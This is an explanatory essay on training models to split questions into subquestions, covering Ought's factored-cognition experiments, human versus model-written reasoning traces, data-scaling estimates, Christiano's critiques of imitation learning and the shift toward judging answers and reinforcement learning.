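The decompositions did little to improve the final answers. A model given only the question got 63.6% right, where always giving the more common answer would have scored 53.9%. Searching Wikipedia with the human steps gave 62.0%, and searching with BART's steps gave 61.7%. Searching with the human steps retrieved only 28% of the right paragraphs, compared with 17% for the question alone. When the system was given the right paragraphs directly, it scored 70.7%, and adding the human steps raised this to 72.0%. Experts with access to Wikipedia got 87%. They could reveal the decomposition at any time but used it for only 14% of the questions.

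### A few examples in a prompt

Training on thousands of traces made sense until larger language models provided a cheaper way to get a worker model. These models can often pick up a task from a prompt (the text they read before answering) without further training. The prompt may contain a few worked examples or only an instruction.

In least-to-most prompting, a model first splits a problem into simpler ones and then solves them in order. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this method reached 99.7% accuracy with 14 examples on SCAN, a test of turning commands into sequences of actions. Prompting that only showed the model how to reason in steps reached 16%. SCAN is an artificial test with a small vocabulary, so the result is weak evidence about open-ended questions, but one person can write 14 examples in an afternoon.

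Later models did not need examples. *Transforming Questions and Documents for Semantically Aligned Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a search system in which GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Llama 3.1 split questions given only an instruction. For *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026), researchers read 120 decompositions by a strong open model and judged 103 (86%) valid. The network trained on BREAK scored 54%, though on different questions and by a different standard.

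Human traces are still useful as examples. *MoNaCo* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,315 questions that take people a long time to answer, such as whether women are more likely to lead left-wing parties than right-wing ones in Europe. Answering that one takes 719 Wikipedia pages. Four experienced crowdworkers wrote the decompositions, and ten others answered about 90,000 smaller questions. Unlike BREAK, the collection includes the intermediate answers, which software used to generate the next questions. This is fairly close to Ought's idea of a trace, except that the people answering the smaller questions could also see the original one.

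MoNaCo uses its collection to test existing models, whereas a developer in 2018 would have wanted to train a worker model on it. Putting 21 complete examples in the prompt improved all seven models it was tried on, by between 1 and 6 points out of 100. GPT-4o's score rose from 49.0 to 55.1. Shorter explanations in place of the full chain of steps did not help, and neither did telling the models to think step by step.

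Prompting gives designers less control over how a worker reasons than training on recorded decompositions does. A model trained on the records Ought wanted would have learned to split questions from chosen examples of careful work, whereas a prompted model learned to do so from its developer's training data, most of which nobody selected for that purpose. To find out whether they endorse the prompted model's steps, people have to read them afterwards.

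### People as editors of model traces

Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) for this kind of reading. It records the input and output of every call to a language model and shows the calls as a tree that people can open at any point. A tree may contain thousands of calls, so ICE can also list all calls of one type side by side.

*Iterated Decomposition* describes how Ought used ICE. A developer writes a simple procedure, which Ought called a "recipe", for a task and runs it on examples with known answers. When an answer is wrong, the developer looks through the trace for the step that failed, rewrites that step or splits it further, and runs the recipe again. Recipes serve the same purpose as people's stored actions in Affable, except that a language model handles steps whose wording varies too much for a cache.

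One task was to find out whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, to describe it. At first, a program picked the paragraph of the published paper that it ranked most relevant, and a language model answered from that paragraph alone. This system was right about whether there was a placebo in 71% of 48 trials, and described the placebo correctly in 25% of 20 trials. The traces showed that all 14 trials it got wrong on the first question had used a placebo, but the program had not picked the passage that mentioned it most clearly.

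The developers changed the first step in two ways. The model now identified what each paragraph implied about a placebo, and it listed the groups of patients and judged whether one was a placebo group. To describe the placebo, it read several of the most relevant paragraphs together. Accuracy rose to 98% on whether there was a placebo and 65% on describing it. The new traces showed that reading every paragraph accounted for almost all of the first gain, and that listing the groups contributed almost nothing. Without the traces, the developers might well have credited the list of groups, which was the more sophisticated idea and was modelled on their own reasoning.

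A simple program that looked for words such as "placebo" was nearly as good at detecting placebos, at 94%, but described only 10% of them correctly. The recipes also raised accuracy from 53% to 70% on judging how well patients had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on answering questions about research papers on language processing. They helped mostly by getting the model to make better use of long texts, which models at the time did poorly.

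Ought also tried fine-tuning a model for one of the steps, which was to find the passages about whether patients had kept to their treatment. Training on expert-corrected examples raised accuracy from 72% to 94%, but a carefully worded prompt did about as well without any training examples. Ought concluded that fine-tuning was worth considering when a task is hard to describe but examples are easy to collect, or when a smaller model would save money. This seems a good rule for worker models in general. Deciding how to split an open-ended question is hard to describe, but good examples of it have also been hard to collect.

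The method leaves two parts of the original plan undone. The developers do almost all of the splitting, so the model rarely has to choose a subquestion. They also needed the correct answers to find the faulty steps.

### From experiments to Elicit

By then, Ought had given up running experiments for their own sake. Its staff explained why in Ought's *AMA*, an August 2022 question-and-answer session on an online forum. They had found choosing a good task for their experiments about as hard as designing the method they were testing. They could have people split up essays, SAT questions or film reviews, but when an experiment failed, they could not tell whether the method or the task was at fault. The findings seemed brittle and unlikely to hold up in real use.

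Elicit, Ought's research assistant, would supply real tasks. It had about 10,000 users a month at the time and answered questions about scientific papers, such as whether a study was double-blind. That question can be split into whether the participants knew which treatment they were getting and whether the researchers knew, and these can be split further, down to whether a given paragraph mentions a placebo. Staff described the language models that would answer these smaller questions as "barely capable enough to be acceptable stand-ins for crowd workers", and said this limited what they could learn.

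They also thought that a for-profit company would have found it harder to balance research against the needs of a product. Elicit has since become one. According to Ought's *Updates*, it is now an independent public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit) and has raised $9 million from investors. Elicit kept the part of Ought's plan in which a model does small tasks, each simple enough to check, but not the crowd of human workers whose traces would train that model.

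### Fine-tuning on human decompositions since 2025

A few researchers still train models on decompositions by people, mostly for specialised subjects. In *One More Question is Enough*, Wang, Sabanis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small version of Llama 3.1 on 3,073 conversations in which experts had worked through a financial question in steps. For example, a question about the return on an investment is split into questions about the initial sum, the proceeds and the percentage change. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model when its subquestions led another model to the right answer, with the highest reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

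Three models, tested on two sets of questions, answered 48.6% correctly on average without help. The best of several prompting methods, which gave the models examples of questions split into parts, raised this to 52.1%. The trained model's subquestions raised it to 57.1%.

The human examples were necessary but did not determine the final behaviour. Reinforcement learning without them gave about the same accuracy as no training. After learning from the experts, the model asked about six subquestions per problem. Adding reinforcement learning reduced this to an average of 1.2, and this new approach was more useful to another model.

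Wang and colleagues also found that stronger models benefited less. Across four sets of questions, GPT-3.5 gained 10.5 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 0.6. The score of o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, fell from 67.9 to 59.1. Today's leading models are more like o3-mini than GPT-3.5, so a separate model that splits questions for them may well hinder them. *Iterated Decomposition* made a similar prediction in 2023, arguing that without better tools for supervising individual steps, models trained on results would eventually "crush" those that worked through steps people could follow.

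Ma, Jiang and Huang (2025), in *Problem-Solving Logic Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning for LLMs Complex Reasoning*, fine-tuned a small model on BREAK to help write a worker's prompt, not to act as a worker itself. The model recognises which operations a question requires. They used it to choose worked examples with similar operations for the prompt and to arrange them from fewest steps to most. Average accuracy on five tests was 72.4%, compared with 70.1% for the best rival way of choosing examples. The advantage disappeared when the same examples were put in random order.

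Developers who still want a model that specialises in splitting questions can use another model to write the training data. In *Better Decomposition, Free Aggregation*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 59,688 decompositions written by a model about thirty times its size. A program kept only decompositions whose last subquestion, with the earlier answers filled in, stayed close in meaning to the original question. On the hardest of three tests, their system averaged 38.8 out of 100 across nine languages, compared with 29.9 for the strongest rival that also split questions. It did worse than that rival in French. Some of the improvement came from other parts of the system, such as translating a question into English only when the first attempt to split it failed.

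## How much human data is needed

A worker model saves effort only if people have to record far fewer steps than the model will later take. In the 2018 experiments, 6,000 to 24,000 queries to H were enough for each task, but the tasks had simple rules and used no ordinary language. Ought tried to estimate how much data real questions would need before collecting much of it. Since then, language models have learned to reason at length from a thousand examples or fewer, although other models wrote most of those examples.

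### Counting the queries to H

The argument for needing little human data is that, in iterated amplification, H' learns only to split questions and combine answers. Christiano and colleagues counted the queries made during training to H, the program that stood in for a human expert. The last column below shows how long a person would have needed to answer them at one minute per query.

| Task | Queries to H | Time for a person |
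|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | 6,000 | 100 hours |
| Permutation powering | 7,000 | 117 hours |
| Wildcard search | 10,000 | 167 hours |
| Union find | 20,000 | 333 hours |
| Shortest path | 24,000 | 400 hours |

Learning the tasks directly took tens of millions of correct answers. At a minute each, even ten million would take a person more than 80 years of full-time work.

Christiano and colleagues expected the same pattern in realistic tasks, because splitting a question with X's help can't be harder than answering it alone. Anyone who could answer it alone could ignore X. But this argument only covers how hard the work is for the expert, whose choices may still be hard to copy. An experienced planner may decide in seconds which part of a transit proposal to question, but a model might need to see a great many such decisions before it could predict the next one.

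The figures also reflect how simple the rules were. In permutation powering, the exponent was written in binary, so H' could halve it and round down just by dropping the last digit. Most problems used a vocabulary of 10 to 30 symbols. The two tasks with the most complicated rules, union find and shortest path, needed two to four times as many queries as the others. Christiano and colleagues warned that realistic tasks would probably need much more data, and that H' might have to be a high-quality language model.

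On the other hand, H' started with no knowledge. A person could have learned the halving rule from one sentence, so many of the 7,000 queries probably went toward teaching H' basics that a language model already has. H' also doesn't have to imitate the human perfectly. Even if ten copies of X working together do only 10% better than one, their answers are still worth learning from.

### One demonstration, many examples

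Another reason for optimism is Stuhlmüller's point that a decomposition works like an algorithm, which software can run on large datasets. Suppose a worker shows how to check whether a news article gives a source for a claim: find the sentence that makes the claim, then look for a named person or document, first in that sentence and then in the ones on either side. A model could apply the steps from this one demonstration to a million articles and produce a million questions with answers.

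These examples would be very useful for distillation, which needs many pairs of questions and answers. They would be less useful for training a worker model, because they repeat one method a million times and never show when to use a different one. The amount of human data needed would therefore depend mainly on how many different methods people have to demonstrate. Six recorded actions were enough for finding the length of a list, but nobody knows how many would be needed for open-ended questions.

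Stuhlmüller also suggested first training the model on another task, such as predicting ordinary text. This has since become standard practice and has changed the estimates more than anything else.

### What ordinary questions add

Ordinary questions vary in wording and detail, and workers also have to show how to split many kinds of questions. Nearly all of the Mosaic sessions used SAT reading questions, and Ought wanted to add a wider range of subjects.

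Ought's later experiments suggested that methods might not transfer easily from one subject to another. In 2019, participants judged competing answers to questions about Pitchfork music reviews. Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played, but many of the strategies they tried were too specific to the rules of the game and to music reviews. It concluded that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, would have to work intensively on strategies. Relying on such people makes each good example more expensive.

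The method is also slow. In Mosaic, single reading questions took hours. At 90 seconds a turn, matching the 24,000 queries for shortest path would take 600 hours, twelve times the total for all seven sessions. Ought's participants could have done that in four weeks at their 2019 rate of 150 hours a week. If realistic questions needed a hundred times as many steps, the work would have taken them nearly eight years.

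### Estimating the amount in advance

To find out where between these extremes its own questions lay, Ought borrowed a method from Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained models on larger and larger parts of the same dataset, roughly doubling the amount each time. They did this for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and in each case the error followed a power law:

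loss = a × n^(−b)

Here n is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants measured for the task. Multiplying the data by k multiplies the loss by k^(−b), so halving the loss takes 2^(1/b) times as much data.

| b | Where the value comes from | Data needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A common prediction from theory | 4 times as much |
| 0.35 | Steep end of the usual range in practice | 7 times |
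| 0.25 | Chosen for illustration | 16 times |
| 0.128 | Translation from German to English | 225 times |
| 0.1 | Chosen for illustration | 1,024 times |
| 0.07 | Flat end of the usual range in practice | 20,000 times |

Whether a project is affordable can therefore depend on a small difference in b. Suppose a developer has 1,000 decompositions and wants to halve the loss. At the $0.40 that crowdworkers earned for each decomposition in BREAK, the full dataset would cost $6,400 if b is 0.25 and about $410,000 if b is 0.1.

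Hestness and colleagues also found that better models lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. The steepness seemed to depend on the problem. For decompositions, the problem includes the form in which people write them down, which the designer can change.

Ought repeated the measurements on three small collections of decompositions (Complex Web Questions, numerical estimation and math word problems) and found the same kind of curve. It then collected small samples of different kinds of estimation data and calculated k for each, which helped it choose the strict format of the frog example.

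Ought did not publish the values of k, so this example uses invented figures to show how to make the comparison. Suppose that going from 200 to 400 examples lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.8 when people write freely, and from 2.0 to 1.6 when they follow a strict format. For free writing, b is log₂(2.0/1.8), or about 0.15, and k is about 96. For the strict format, b is about 0.32 and k is about 9. A few hundred examples of each kind are enough to show which kind to collect more of.

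They are much less reliable as a forecast of the final loss. With very little data, a model does hardly better than guessing and the curve is nearly flat, so a slope measured there says little about what happens later. With a great deal of data, the loss approaches a floor that no further examples can lower. Workers create such a floor whenever they make different choices in the same context. In the earlier illustration, 50% of workers estimated a frog's cells from volumes, 30% from weights and 20% from a larger animal. The lowest average loss any model can reach on that choice, using natural logarithms, is

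−(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2) ≈ 1.03

A model whose loss is already below 2.06 can never halve it, because half that loss would be below the floor. A strict format lowers the floor by removing differences in wording, but workers still choose among the three approaches. A model can reach the floor even if the workers' choices were bad.

### A thousand reasoning traces

Later language models contain far more knowledge than GPT-2 did, and two projects from early 2025 tested how little extra training they need. Both used reasoning traces, in which a model writes out its working before giving an answer. Unlike a worker's trace, a reasoning trace has a single author with access to the whole problem throughout.

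*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had one of Google's Gemini models write a trace for each. It selected 1,000 that were well formatted, difficult and varied, and used them to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on all 59,000 traces gave 53.3%, which is only one more problem correct out of 30. Training on 1,000 traces chosen at random gave 36.7%, which suggests that careful selection made up for most of the missing data.

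*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same model on traces from three other reasoning models. It ranked the traces by length and by how often they contained words associated with checking and exploring, such as "verify" and "perhaps". The table shows accuracy on the same exam.

| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 16.5% |
| 400 | 57.5% |
| 800 | 63.3% |
| 2,000 | 69.6% |

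The two projects started from the same model but measured its original accuracy as 26.7% and 16.5%, so small differences on this exam mean little. The gain in accuracy from the first 400 traces is much too large to be noise. After that, the returns look like an ordinary learning curve, with the share of wrong answers falling from 42.5% at 400 traces to 30.4% at 2,000. If this followed a power law, the exponent b would be about 0.21, and halving the errors would take about 28 times as much data.

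Muennighoff and colleagues think the model had already seen a lot of reasoning in its original training and that the thousand examples only activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion. The best evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who trained an older Qwen model of the same size and design on their 800 traces. Its original training had included less good mathematical material, and it scored 9.2%. A newer Qwen model with only 3 billion parameters scored 2.5%.

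A small dataset can therefore be enough to train a worker model if the underlying language model can already split questions. This seems likely for common kinds of question, since later models can do it when given only an instruction. It is less likely for the unusual methods that Ought hoped its workers would develop, because few people have written them down.

The small totals also leave out the work of selecting the examples. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and kept the 2,125 that a strong model solved in only one, two or three of 32 attempts. They could filter this way because the problems had known answers. A designer who wants the best thousand decompositions of open-ended questions would need people to judge the candidates.

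### Fifty solutions by people

This evidence does not show whether a thousand traces written by people would work as well. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*. They compared a reasoning model's solutions to 50 mathematics problems with solutions by volunteers who had taken part in mathematics competitions, including students, professors and engineers.

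The volunteers' solutions went through four versions. In the first, the volunteers explained their thinking in as much detail as they could. The second divided each solution into marked stages, such as a direct attempt, an obstacle and another approach. The third added simple special cases. The fourth put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them, because people usually write up a solution after finding it and tend to state conclusions before the steps that led to them.

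Du and colleagues fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on each set and tested it on 256 competition problems. The table shows its average accuracy on a single attempt and the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 attempts.

| Training data | Examples | Single attempt | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, correct answers | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| Reasoning model, wrong answers | 50 | 21.2% | 33.6% |
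| People, first version | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| People, fourth version | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| People, fourth version edited by a model | 50 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Ordinary language model | 4,953 | 11.5% | 14.5% |

A larger model without this training scored 11.7% and 16.1%. Training on 20 traces from the reasoning model was enough to beat it. Training on the human solutions never beat it on single attempts, and three rounds of revision did not help. Length does not explain the difference, because the human solutions were nearly as long as the reasoning model's.

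Du and colleagues suspect that variety in style was part of the problem. Several people wrote the solutions, and 50 examples may be too few for a model to find what they have in common. Results improved after a model edited the solutions, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since the editing changed more than the style.

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that wording matters. It compares small models trained on human solutions to competition problems, on solutions written by a larger model, or on human solutions that the larger model reworded without adding details. The table shows accuracy on 500 test problems for two sizes of Google's Gemma model.

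| Training data | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17% | 30% |
| Human solutions, reworded by a model | 20% | 37% |
| Model's solutions, correct answers | 23% | 34% |
| Model's solutions, wrong answers | 19% | 32% |

For the larger Gemma, reworded human solutions were the best training data. The human reasoning was evidently good, but the model had trouble learning from the original wording. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports a similar effect between models. Traces a model had written itself were better training data for it than traces from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, which differed in notation and level of detail.

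These results fit Ought's experience in 2019. A strict format makes workers write alike, which should reduce the number of examples a model needs. The software also records each step as the worker takes it, so worker traces show the steps in their real order, unlike the volunteers' solutions. Having a model reword the traces could help further, though someone would have to check that it had not changed the reasoning.

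The success of traces with wrong answers is less encouraging, because if 50 traces work equally well whether their answers are right or wrong, the model is probably learning a general way of working from them and very little about which steps are good. A designer who chose 50 examples for their careful judgment could not count on the model to learn that judgment. However, many traces with wrong answers contain mostly sound steps, and Chandra and colleagues found that accuracy dropped to 8% when they trained the smaller Gemma entirely on deliberately flawed reasoning. Correct answers also mattered more in a number puzzle that required every operation to be exact. The same model scored 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones.

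### Two people and a day of computer work

Developers now often let models write the training data. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes this as practical for smaller models, because powerful models already produce many well-formed traces. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, He, Jin and Liu (2025) combined human and model-written data. Their data resembles a worker's trace more closely than a mathematical solution does. They recorded two people doing 312 tasks on Windows computers, with a screenshot and a mouse or keyboard action for every step. This took one day, at about three minutes a task.

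The researchers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet add a plausible thought behind each recorded action, along with other actions that would also have made sense at that point. The alternative actions let the model also learn from good steps that the recorded person didn't take. This turned the 312 recordings into 27,000 training examples. Judging by the lengths of the recordings, people took only about 3,000 of those steps, and Claude suggested the rest.

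The trained model completed about 2.4 times as many test tasks as the model it started from, and 10% more than Claude. It also did better than models trained on the human recordings alone or on 3,120 complete attempts by Claude at the same tasks. So a small amount of human data was valuable even with a strong model available, apparently because it provided realistic situations in which Claude could suggest actions.

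With this method, people still need to correct a model's mistakes. In every training example, a person took the earlier steps, so the data never included recovery from a model's bad step. The added thoughts were Claude's guesses and may differ from what the two people were thinking.

Something similar could work for question trees. People would record a few hundred trees, and a model would suggest other subquestions at each step. But if the designers wanted to train only on steps that people endorse, someone would have to read the suggestions. At a minute each, checking 24,000 of them would take 400 hours, compared with about 16 hours to record the original tasks.

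## Copying the worker or rewarding good steps

A person can often check a suggested step in less time than it takes to write a good one. This was one reason Ought switched in 2019 from having people answer questions by splitting them up to having people judge answers. Another was that a model may be unable to copy its workers exactly, and a demonstration doesn't show what the model should do when it can't.

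### A robot that imitates best by failing

Christiano's main objection to copying appears in *Against mimicry*, a post on Arbital from his blog about controlling AI systems. The post discusses a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do and does that. Christiano thought the obvious problems were manageable. If the machine has a different body or different senses, the person can demonstrate by remote control. If the person is too clumsy to do the task that way, they can use another AI system as a tool, and the copycat can imitate the two of them together. The human expert in iterated amplification similarly answers with the help of X. Copying was also attractive for safety, since a perfect copycat never does anything its user wouldn't do.

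Most machines can't copy a person perfectly. In Christiano's example, a person stacks some blocks in about 3 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the same blocks, but it can knock the pile over almost exactly as the person does.

Suppose that the robot fails with probability q and otherwise stacks the blocks slowly. The person never stacks them slowly, so the chance that both do the same thing in a given trial is 0.05q. This is highest when q is 1, which means that the robot fails every time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, leads to the same result. If r(x) is the robot's probability of behaving in a certain way and h(x) is the person's, it is

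Σ r(x) log(r(x) / h(x))

For a robot that always fails, this is log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. For a robot that ever stacks the blocks slowly, it is infinite, because h is zero for slow stacking, which the person never does. Behaviour cloning has the same bias. If the robot can't make the fast method any more likely, any probability it gives to slow stacking must be taken from failing, which is in the recordings, so the loss goes up.

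A worker model could have the same problem. Suppose 95% of workers who see a paragraph answer a question about it directly, and 5% reply that they can't tell. A small model reads too poorly to answer directly but could work out the answer by asking three subquestions. Since no worker did that, the closest the model can come to copying them is to always reply that it can't tell.

Christiano concluded that the obvious response is to give the machine something to maximise. This could be the result, such as a stack of blocks, or a person's rating of how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. The two lead to quite different systems, because only the rating rewards the machine for working in a way people approve of.

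### When copying is harder than doing the task

Christiano returned to the subject in an online discussion of debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge chooses between them. He wrote that imitating an expert exactly is generally much harder than solving the problem the expert is working on. But an inexact copy may lose whatever made the original work. If a robot roughly imitates the movement of an arm that picks up a glass, there is no particular reason why it should end up holding the glass, since its hand could stay within a centimetre of the right path and still miss.

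He saw a further difficulty for models that write an answer one piece at a time, as language models do. Predicting each piece from the ones before it may be harder than producing a complete answer in some other way. For example, a person can write "8,633 = 89 × 97" by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them, but a model that copies this from left to right has to factor 8,633 before it can write 89. The volunteers who wrote mathematical solutions for Du and colleagues caused a milder form of this problem when they stated conclusions before the steps that had led to them.

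Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, asked about designing a strong cipher, where one subtask is trying to break a proposed design. A worker demonstrating this subtask would apparently have to be an expert codebreaker and would be limited to known methods, whereas a judge would only have to recognise a successful attack.

Christiano disagreed, because a worker can demonstrate trial and error too. The worker could ask for two separate solutions to the problem and one random candidate, have all three evaluated, and keep the best. A model that copied this would be searching for whatever scores well, with roughly the same computation and dangers as reinforcement learning. Christiano wanted a safer way to split the task, but he accepted that some problems can only be solved by trial and error.

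He expected to combine imitation with reinforcement learning in the long run. He hesitated only because a judge may not know enough about how a system arrived at an action to score it fairly. He calls this the problem of informed oversight, and thought any approach would have to solve it anyway.

### Meeting the machine halfway

Christiano also looked for a way to repair imitation. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he proposes that the person change how they do the task until the machine can copy them. He describes this as a game with three players. Hugh is a person who can do the task, and Arthur is an AI system that has to learn it. Eva is another AI system, which guesses whether Hugh or Arthur produced a piece of work.

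Arthur's only aim is to pass for Hugh. Hugh also tries to pass for Arthur, but he has to complete the task every time. In the block-stacking task, Eva would soon learn that a collapsed pile must be Arthur's, so Arthur would gain nothing by failing. If Arthur switched to stacking slowly, Eva would learn to recognise that too. Hugh would then slow down to 10 seconds himself, and by the time Eva could no longer tell them apart, Arthur would have learned to stack the blocks.

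The idea extends generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces outputs such as pictures and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) also draws on these networks to learn from an expert's recorded behaviour. The learner there has no contact with the expert, so the expert can't adjust, whereas Christiano's game relies mainly on the expert's adjustments.

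Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* shows why this matters with a video game example. A human player sometimes collects a star, which the machine can't learn to do. Eva may then learn that anyone who collects a star is human. A machine that keeps trying to get stars may finish with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways. Christiano proposes that the human find out what Eva has learned, stop collecting stars and score points in other ways.

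Arthur can learn a task only if he and Hugh can both do it in ways that Eva can't tell apart, a limit Christiano calls the intersection of the two players. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they have no way of moving in common, so Arthur learns nothing. Hugh also has to understand how Eva tells him from Arthur, which could be difficult if Eva is a large neural network. Experience with adversarial networks suggests that Eva and Arthur also have to stay about equally capable for the training to work.

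Playing every round would take a lot of Hugh's time, so Christiano suggested letting Arthur act alone most of the time and setting aside an occasional decision to check. On those decisions, Hugh would choose his own action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva would try to tell which was which. If Eva guessed correctly, Eva would gain one point and Arthur would lose one. A wrong guess would do the reverse. Since Arthur couldn't predict which decisions would be checked, it would have to treat all of them as part of the game.

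Christiano noted that researchers already do something similar informally, by choosing tasks that current systems can manage and demonstrating them in ways those systems can copy. The strict format for Ought's question about the frog is an example, since people gave up their own phrasing so that GPT-2 could learn from them. The three revisions of the volunteers' solutions in the experiment by Du and colleagues were also meant to make the solutions easier for a model to copy. They didn't help, but the researchers had no Eva to show them what made the human solutions hard to copy.

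### From producing answers to choosing between them

In March 2019, Ought switched its experiments from what it called factored generation to factored evaluation. In factored generation, a participant asked to find all the nouns in a sentence would return a list of them. In factored evaluation, the participant sees two candidate answers, such as "dog" and "cat", and decides which is better. If that is too hard to decide directly, they can split up the decision.

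For machine learning, the advantage is that a judge can rank two steps even when neither matches the recorded one. In the frog example, a judge would prefer asking for the frog's weight over asking for its colour, and that preference can serve as a reward.

Ought had other reasons too. If an expert or a model can already answer a question well, splitting up the work of answering it is wasted effort, and people only need a way to check the answer. Checking is often easier than answering, as with a Sudoku. Factored generation also needed enormous trees for any interesting task. Ought could have let oracles answer for whole branches and had an adversary pick the branches where splitting was most likely to fail, but that would have been close to factored evaluation anyway.

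In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review and each proposed an answer. One was honest and the other was trying to mislead the judge, though neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each one, and a new judge decided between those answers in the same way.

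These trees grew quickly as well. If every judge asks six questions, a tree with three levels below the first judge needs 1 + 6 + 36 + 216, or 259, judges. Ought later had the two experts agree on one branch to explore and concede the rest, which reduces the number of judges to four. Christiano considered this kind of selection the main advantage of debate. An error deep in an amplification tree may never come up in training, but a debater who would win by exposing it has a reason to steer the discussion there.

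By autumn 2019, Ought had not yet shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer. The switch had therefore replaced the unproven assumption that people can split up the work of answering with another unproven assumption, that they can split up the work of judging. Ought also still needed worker models, because a judge who asks questions in a workspace is still a worker, and Ought planned for models to eventually take over the judging along with everything else.

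Stuhlmüller had reached a similar view of the distilled model. In his comment on the 2018 talk, he wrote that he would now describe its training as reinforcement learning. He thought imitation was easier to explain, but that a developer would probably need reinforcement learning to be competitive.

### Novels: what an hour of human work buys

Wu and colleagues' work on summarising novels is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of training in a tree of small tasks. A fixed program cut an average book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens each, then joined the model's summaries, 10 to 13 at a time, to form the text for the next level up. There was usually one more level above that before the final summary.

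People wrote some summaries for behaviour cloning and chose between pairs of the model's own. A second model, the reward model, learned from these choices to give each summary a score. The difference between two scores predicts the log odds that a person will prefer one summary, A, to the other, B:

log(P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)) = score(A) − score(B)

If A scores one point more than B, for example, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring summaries more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. The software scored every summary separately, rewarding good steps rather than a good final answer, so a passage summary received no extra reward if the summary of the whole book turned out well.

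Wu and colleagues also measured how long the two jobs took. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, writing a summary another 4 and comparing two summaries 1.5. A single comparison therefore saved only 2.5 of the 6.5 minutes needed to read and summarise a passage. But people usually made three comparisons after one reading, which in practice brought the time down to 1.8 minutes per comparison. The table shows the results for a model with 6 billion parameters that summarised passages from the beginnings of books, with hours calculated from these timings.

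| Training | Summaries written | Comparisons | Human time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 10,000 | 0 | 1,083 hours | |
| Cloning, then reinforcement | 5,000 | 5,000 | 692 hours | About as good as cloning 10,000 |
| Cloning | 20,000 | 0 | 2,167 hours | |
| Cloning, then reinforcement | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,383 hours | Significantly better than cloning 20,000 |

Reinforcement learning needed about 36% less human time in both cases, and in the larger one it also gave better summaries. This is striking because a comparison between two summaries provides less than one bit of information, whereas a written summary may contain thousands. The likely explanation is that another written summary mostly repeats what the model has already learned, while a comparison evaluates the model's current output, including its mistakes.

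Every reinforcement run started from a model trained on thousands of written summaries, so the experiment does not show that judgments can replace demonstrations altogether. Wu and colleagues concluded that comparisons become more efficient once a model passes a certain level of quality. Their evidence also concerns writing summaries, and nobody in the project demonstrated or judged a way of splitting up a task.

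On whole books, the largest models trained with reinforcement learning scored significantly higher than those trained only by cloning, although they had also received much more data. Rewards were harder to use higher up the tree. Training on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the summary above them worked about as well as training on all levels, and the final model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. One possible reason is that mistakes lower down made the rewards above them less reliable, since people agreed less often about which summary was better when they had to judge from incoherent text.

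Reinforcement learning also tended to narrow the model's style. At one point, the model strongly favoured summaries that began with somebody reflecting on something. From then on, the team started each round of reinforcement learning from its latest supervised model, which was trained on written summaries, instead of from the best reinforced model.

### Rewarding the answer and leaving the steps alone

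Some later systems were trained without human judgments of the steps. The best-known is R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that R1's developers rewarded it for correct answers instead of teaching it from reasoning examples that people had selected. The company says the model learned strategies such as checking its own work through this training. DeepSeek argued in *Nature* in 2025 that training on human-written reasoning limits a model's performance to the level of the examples.

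R1-Zero was the purest version. DeepSeek trained it from a language model without supervised fine-tuning, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). Simple programs checked whether each answer was right, for instance by running the model's code, and whether it was in the required format.

The training method, group relative policy optimization, has the model make several attempts at the same problem and compares them. Each attempt gets this value, which determines how much more or less likely it becomes:

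(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

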